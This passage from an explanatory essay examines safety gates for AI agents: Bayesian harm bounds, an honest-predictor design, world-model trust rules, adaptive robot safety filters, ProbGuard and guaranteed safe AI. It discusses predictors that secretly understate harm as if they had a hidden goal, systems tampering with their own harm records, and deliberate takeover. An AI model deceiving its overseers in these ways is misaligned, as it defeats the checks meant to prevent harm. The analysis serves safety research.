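| C | 10% | 30% |
| D | 4% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 7.7 percent, so a gate that used the average would allow the action under a limit of 10 percent. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the pessimistic gate keeps A, B and C, and refuses the action because C predicts a 30 percent chance of harm. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it drops C as well as D and allows the action.

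To state the guarantee, let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its probability before any data came in, and $K_t$ the set of theories the gate keeps at time $t$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in K_t} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

for every action $x$ at every time $t$. The proof relies on the fact that data produced by the true theory rarely make that theory look implausible. The chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Otherwise its probability stays above $\alpha$, so the gate always keeps it, and the most pessimistic theory in the set predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

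The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those considered. If every theory leaves out secondary explosions, as the American method did at Hawija, they may all predict that the bombs will damage only one shed. Even when the true theory is included, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00005 for 1,024 equally probable theories and a 5 percent chance of failure. With a threshold that low, the gate keeps theories that few people would call plausible.

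### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An agent plays for up to 25 turns and learns which arms pay best. There are 1,024 possible theories about what determines the payouts. If a payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The arms that pay most are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

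Over 10,000 games, a gate with $\alpha$ close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the gate rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than a gate that averaged the theories' predictions. The guarantee is useful only at low values of $\alpha$, where the agent gets little done.

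A second test recorded how often the gate overestimated harm. For larger values of $\alpha$, the gate overestimated harm much more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for safer arms. For arms with a 50 percent chance of exploding, it usually underestimated the danger. A validator who looked only at the overall share of overestimates would miss this.

For comparison, Bengio and colleagues ran a gate that used the true theory. When it limited the chance of harm to 10 percent per action, games still often ended in explosions. If every action had a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 turns would be $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or 93 percent. Even with perfect predictions, a limit on each action is not enough when risks accumulate.

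The rule also depends on accurate records of harm. A theory that predicts what people record as harm will fit the data at least as well as one that predicts actual harm, and it will fit better once the records contain errors. Central Command still rates the deaths from the strike at Mosul University as "non-credible", so a system that learned from Central Command's records would count that strike as harmless. Bengio and colleagues show that a small $\alpha$ keeps both theories under consideration until the first recording failure. This could help a system avoid tampering with its own records, but it doesn't help if the records were wrong from the start.

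### An honest predictor can still be mistaken

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes this kind of uncertainty in a larger design called Scientist AI, which is meant to stay uncertain about how the world works and what people want, and therefore to act cautiously. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a formal safety argument for the design's central part, a predictor that estimates how probable statements are.

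The training data distinguish facts from claims. "An officer reported no civilian deaths" is a fact about the report, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether anyone died. This deals with part of the problem of bad records, as long as other evidence about any deaths exists.

The gate asks the predictor how probable a specified harm is if it releases an answer, $p_1$, and if it withholds the answer, $p_0$. It withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm rise by at least a set threshold:

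$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \text{threshold}$$

With a threshold of 0.5 on the increase in log-odds, the gate withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 to 2 percent, because the log-odds rise by 0.70. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 40 to 41 percent, because the log-odds rise by only 0.04. The gate is therefore stricter about an added percentage point of risk when harm is rare than when its chance is near 50 percent.

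The main theorem concerns dangerous predictors, meaning those that would understate harm in a coordinated way, as if they had a hidden goal. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most $C \times R$. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a dangerous predictor needs many matching errors, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The argument is theoretical, and they offer no measured value for either quantity.

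The argument excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it defines safety relative to the best conclusions the data support, not relative to the real world. It is therefore about a predictor with hidden aims, whereas most of the wrong permissions in the earlier cases came from missing facts, bad assumptions or outdated information.

### Comparing the advantage with the error

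Dual-Frontier, the method from Zhu and colleagues, compares a proposed action with a reference, which is what the agent would otherwise do. The agent acts on the world model's proposal only if

$$T = S - B - \xi > 0$$

where $S$ is the predicted advantage over the reference, $B$ a bound on how far the model's errors could distort the comparison, and $\xi$ an allowance for noise in estimating $S$. If $S$ is larger than $\xi$ but not large enough to cover $B$ as well, the proposal is promising but unproven, so the agent keeps to the reference and spends its effort on checking the model.

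Suppose each step can earn at most 100 dollars, the agent knows the rewards exactly, and the model's predicted chances for the next state are off by at most 1 percentage point. With $n$ steps left, the error in the predicted value of one option is at most

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n(n-1) \times 100 \times 0.01$$

With five steps left, $b$ is 10 dollars. The comparison involves two options, so $B$ is 20. If the predicted advantage is 35 dollars and the noise allowance is 5, then $T = 35 - 20 - 5 = 10$ and the agent acts. With ten steps left, $b$ is 45 and $B$ is 90, so $T$ is $-60$ and the agent keeps to the reference. The same advantage would justify acting only if the bound on the model's one-step error fell from 1 percentage point to below a third of a point.

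Checking the model that closely takes a lot of data, because cutting the bound to a third requires about nine times as many observations. One of the test worlds has 16 states and four actions. By the paper's general formula, certifying an error of 1 percentage point there with 95 percent confidence takes about 98,000 observations of each action in each state, or over six million in all. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that with little evidence, the rule may never let the agent act on the model.

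An agent can reuse the evidence, though, if the world stays the same. In a simpler test, one shared check covered 200 later decisions with 664 observations, but checking each decision separately took 350,400.

Zhu and colleagues tested 11,520 proposals in simulated worlds. Accepting every proposal with a positive predicted advantage led to harmful decisions 5.10 percent of the time, and their rule cut this to 0.30 percent. "Harmful" means worse than the reference in total reward, so the rule protects against a side effect only if the reward counts it. If the reference itself does damage, an action that beats it could still exceed a limit.

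They also tested the rule on three sets of tasks in which an agent has to call software tools correctly. These are average success rates for two small agents:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always accept the world model's revision | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Best competing rule | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Accepting every revision made both agents worse, so deciding when to trust the model mattered a lot. With Llama, removing only the allowance for model error lowered success from 91.6 to 87.3 percent. Because these tasks are too complex for the strict certificate, Zhu and colleagues estimated the model's error from a fifth of the tasks, for which they had the right answers. They measured correct tool calls and did not measure how much damage was avoided.

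This kind of estimate guarantees only a limit on the share of all proposals that the gate wrongly accepts. If that limit is 5 percent and an agent makes 1,000 proposals, the expected number of wrong acceptances is at most 50. But if the gate accepts only 100 of those proposals, half of them could be bad. The guarantee also assumes that new proposals resemble those used for the estimate, so retries can weaken it.

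### Growing more cautious as errors appear

A robot gets new camera images many times a second, so it can check each prediction almost immediately. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses these checks to adjust a safety filter, a program that takes control from the robot's usual policy when danger is near.

The filter relies on a learned safety score $V(z)$ for each state $z$. A negative score means that the robot will fail whatever it does next. An ordinary filter scores the predicted next state, $\hat z$, and switches to a backup policy if the score is too low. Cao and Bansal use the lowest score among all states within a distance $q$ of the prediction:

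$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z-\hat z\| \le q} V(z)$$

The distance $q$ depends on past gaps between the predicted states and those inferred from the camera images. It tends to grow, up to a fixed maximum, after a gap larger than $q$ and to shrink after a smaller one. With the published settings, the gap is meant to exceed $q$ in about one step in five.

In one experiment, a simulated car reached a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Two competing filters let it hit an obstacle. One of them checks for disagreement among several predictors, but their predictions still agreed because they were all wrong in much the same way. As in the committee problem, none of them accounted for the patch. When the car reached the patch, the gap between predicted and observed states rose sharply, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

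In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. Cao and Bansal then made the errors worse by giving the model delayed images or the wrong time step. The new filter then had the highest success rate. The filter based on disagreement had fewer failures than the new one, but it often stalled before finishing.

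In the last test, a real robot arm replayed recorded movements in 480 runs to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When the images were ten steps old, the paper's filter rescued twice as many would-be misses as the best competing filter.

The weakness of this approach is that it responds only after an error has appeared. The filter is most restrictive at the start and relaxes as the predictions prove accurate, so it may be at its least restrictive just before the first large error. Suppose it has recorded 100 small gaps, its adjustable setting is at the target value, and a run of large gaps begins. Under the published update rule, $q$ reaches the size of the large gaps only after the fourth one. At the real robot's 15 steps a second, that takes about a quarter of a second, long enough for a dropped tomato to fall about 35 centimetres.

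Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the gap can exceed $q$, but it is loose. With the real robot's settings and a ten-second task, the limit is 56 percent of the steps, and it holds with only 75 percent probability. The steps with large gaps could also be the dangerous ones. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

The method works best for actions that go wrong gradually and can still be stopped. If a software agent deletes the wrong folder, the first sign of error is the missing folder, and by then the deletion has already happened. A side effect that the sensors can't detect, such as a broken package manager that doesn't show on the screen, never produces a gap.

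### Counting how past runs ended

Records of earlier runs can provide a warning before the current run shows any error. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an agent is to end up in an unsafe state from its current one. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts decide which states are unsafe. The program counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in earlier runs and treats the frequencies as probabilities.

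Suppose a household robot is cooking. From the kitchen, it finishes safely 90 percent of the time and walks out with the stove on 10 percent of the time. Once outside, it returns 70 percent of the time and otherwise starts a fire. Let $h_k$ be the chance of an eventual fire when the robot is in the kitchen and $h_o$ the chance when it is outside. Then

$$h_k = 0.1\,h_o, \qquad h_o = 0.3 + 0.7\,h_k$$

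which gives $h_k \approx 3$ percent and $h_o \approx 32$ percent. If the gate requires at least an 80 percent chance of staying safe, it intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen, before anything has burned.

In simulated household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent still completed 80 percent as many tasks as before. A stricter version that stopped the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Some of the reduction may come from the agent doing less. In driving tests, the longest warning came 15.8 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

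The statistical guarantee covers the error from having a limited number of runs. With enough runs, and under standard assumptions, the estimated probabilities will be within a chosen distance of the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the experts' choice of facts and unsafe states, or changes in the agent since the runs. The model also assumes that the next move depends only on the current state. For example, if the danger depends on how long the stove has been on, the state has to include that time.

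A plain count gives a move that has never been observed a probability of zero, which is a particular problem for rare harms. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the count of every possible move, but the choice of constant may then determine the estimated risk. Suppose a state has occurred 200 times without harm and has four possible next states, one of them harmful. A constant of 1 gives a 1 in 204 chance of harm on the next move, while a constant of 0.1 gives about 1 in 2,004.

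ProbGuard's estimate also applies to the agent's current state, not to a proposed action. A robot about to switch off the stove and one about to walk away from it get the same estimate until one of them moves. The estimate is therefore more useful for deciding when to watch an agent closely than which action to permit.

### Proofs about a model of the world

The most ambitious proposal is "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Each approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. If a full proof isn't possible, the verifier may give an upper bound on the chance of a violation. Bengio and colleagues present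 their 2024 bound as a possible basis for such a verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. Trained simulators whose workings nobody can inspect, such as the video model used to test robots, rank near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level has no world model, because the system would be safe in every possible world.

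A safety proof may not hold in reality if the model behind it is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the stronger objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Their first answer is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This lower bound shrinks with each step, as Lobel and Parr's does.

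A model can also allow for everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. For example, it could include the possibility that a pedestrian steps into the road at any moment, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe in every case. This prevents false permissions caused by wrong guesses about the pedestrian, but the car might be unable to drive past anyone at a normal speed.

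These measures work for uncertainty that somebody has recognized. The value of $\varepsilon$ needs a basis, and tests that never include an effect can't show how often the model gets it wrong. The definition of guaranteed safe AI rightly requires the model to cover every possible effect that matters to the specification, but the verifier can't check this because it examines only the model.

Their second answer is that an AI system dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for good models to exist. This is a reasonable point about a deliberate takeover, but it doesn't apply to side effects. An agent can break something without being able to predict that it will, just as the planners at Hawija could cause the explosion without an accurate model of it.

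Finally, they argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nothing can. This is their strongest answer, because testing also depends on assumptions, which are harder to see. A company that tests a robot in its laboratory, for example, assumes that people's homes are similar. But explicit assumptions help only if someone checks them, and that becomes harder as the model grows.

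Language models could write world models much faster than people can, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could do this. Each wrote formal models of nine simple games, three times per game. Of the 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference model. The most common error was adding structure that the reference didn't have.

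Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because two people can divide the same game into states differently and both be right. The comparison covered only three moves, so some of the exact matches could differ later in the game. Even so, a verifier that checked only for consistency would have accepted nearly all of these models. Simple games have known rules to compare a model with, but Djaffal and colleagues point out that realistic situations may have no single correct model. In those situations, someone would still have to compare the model's predictions with what happens.
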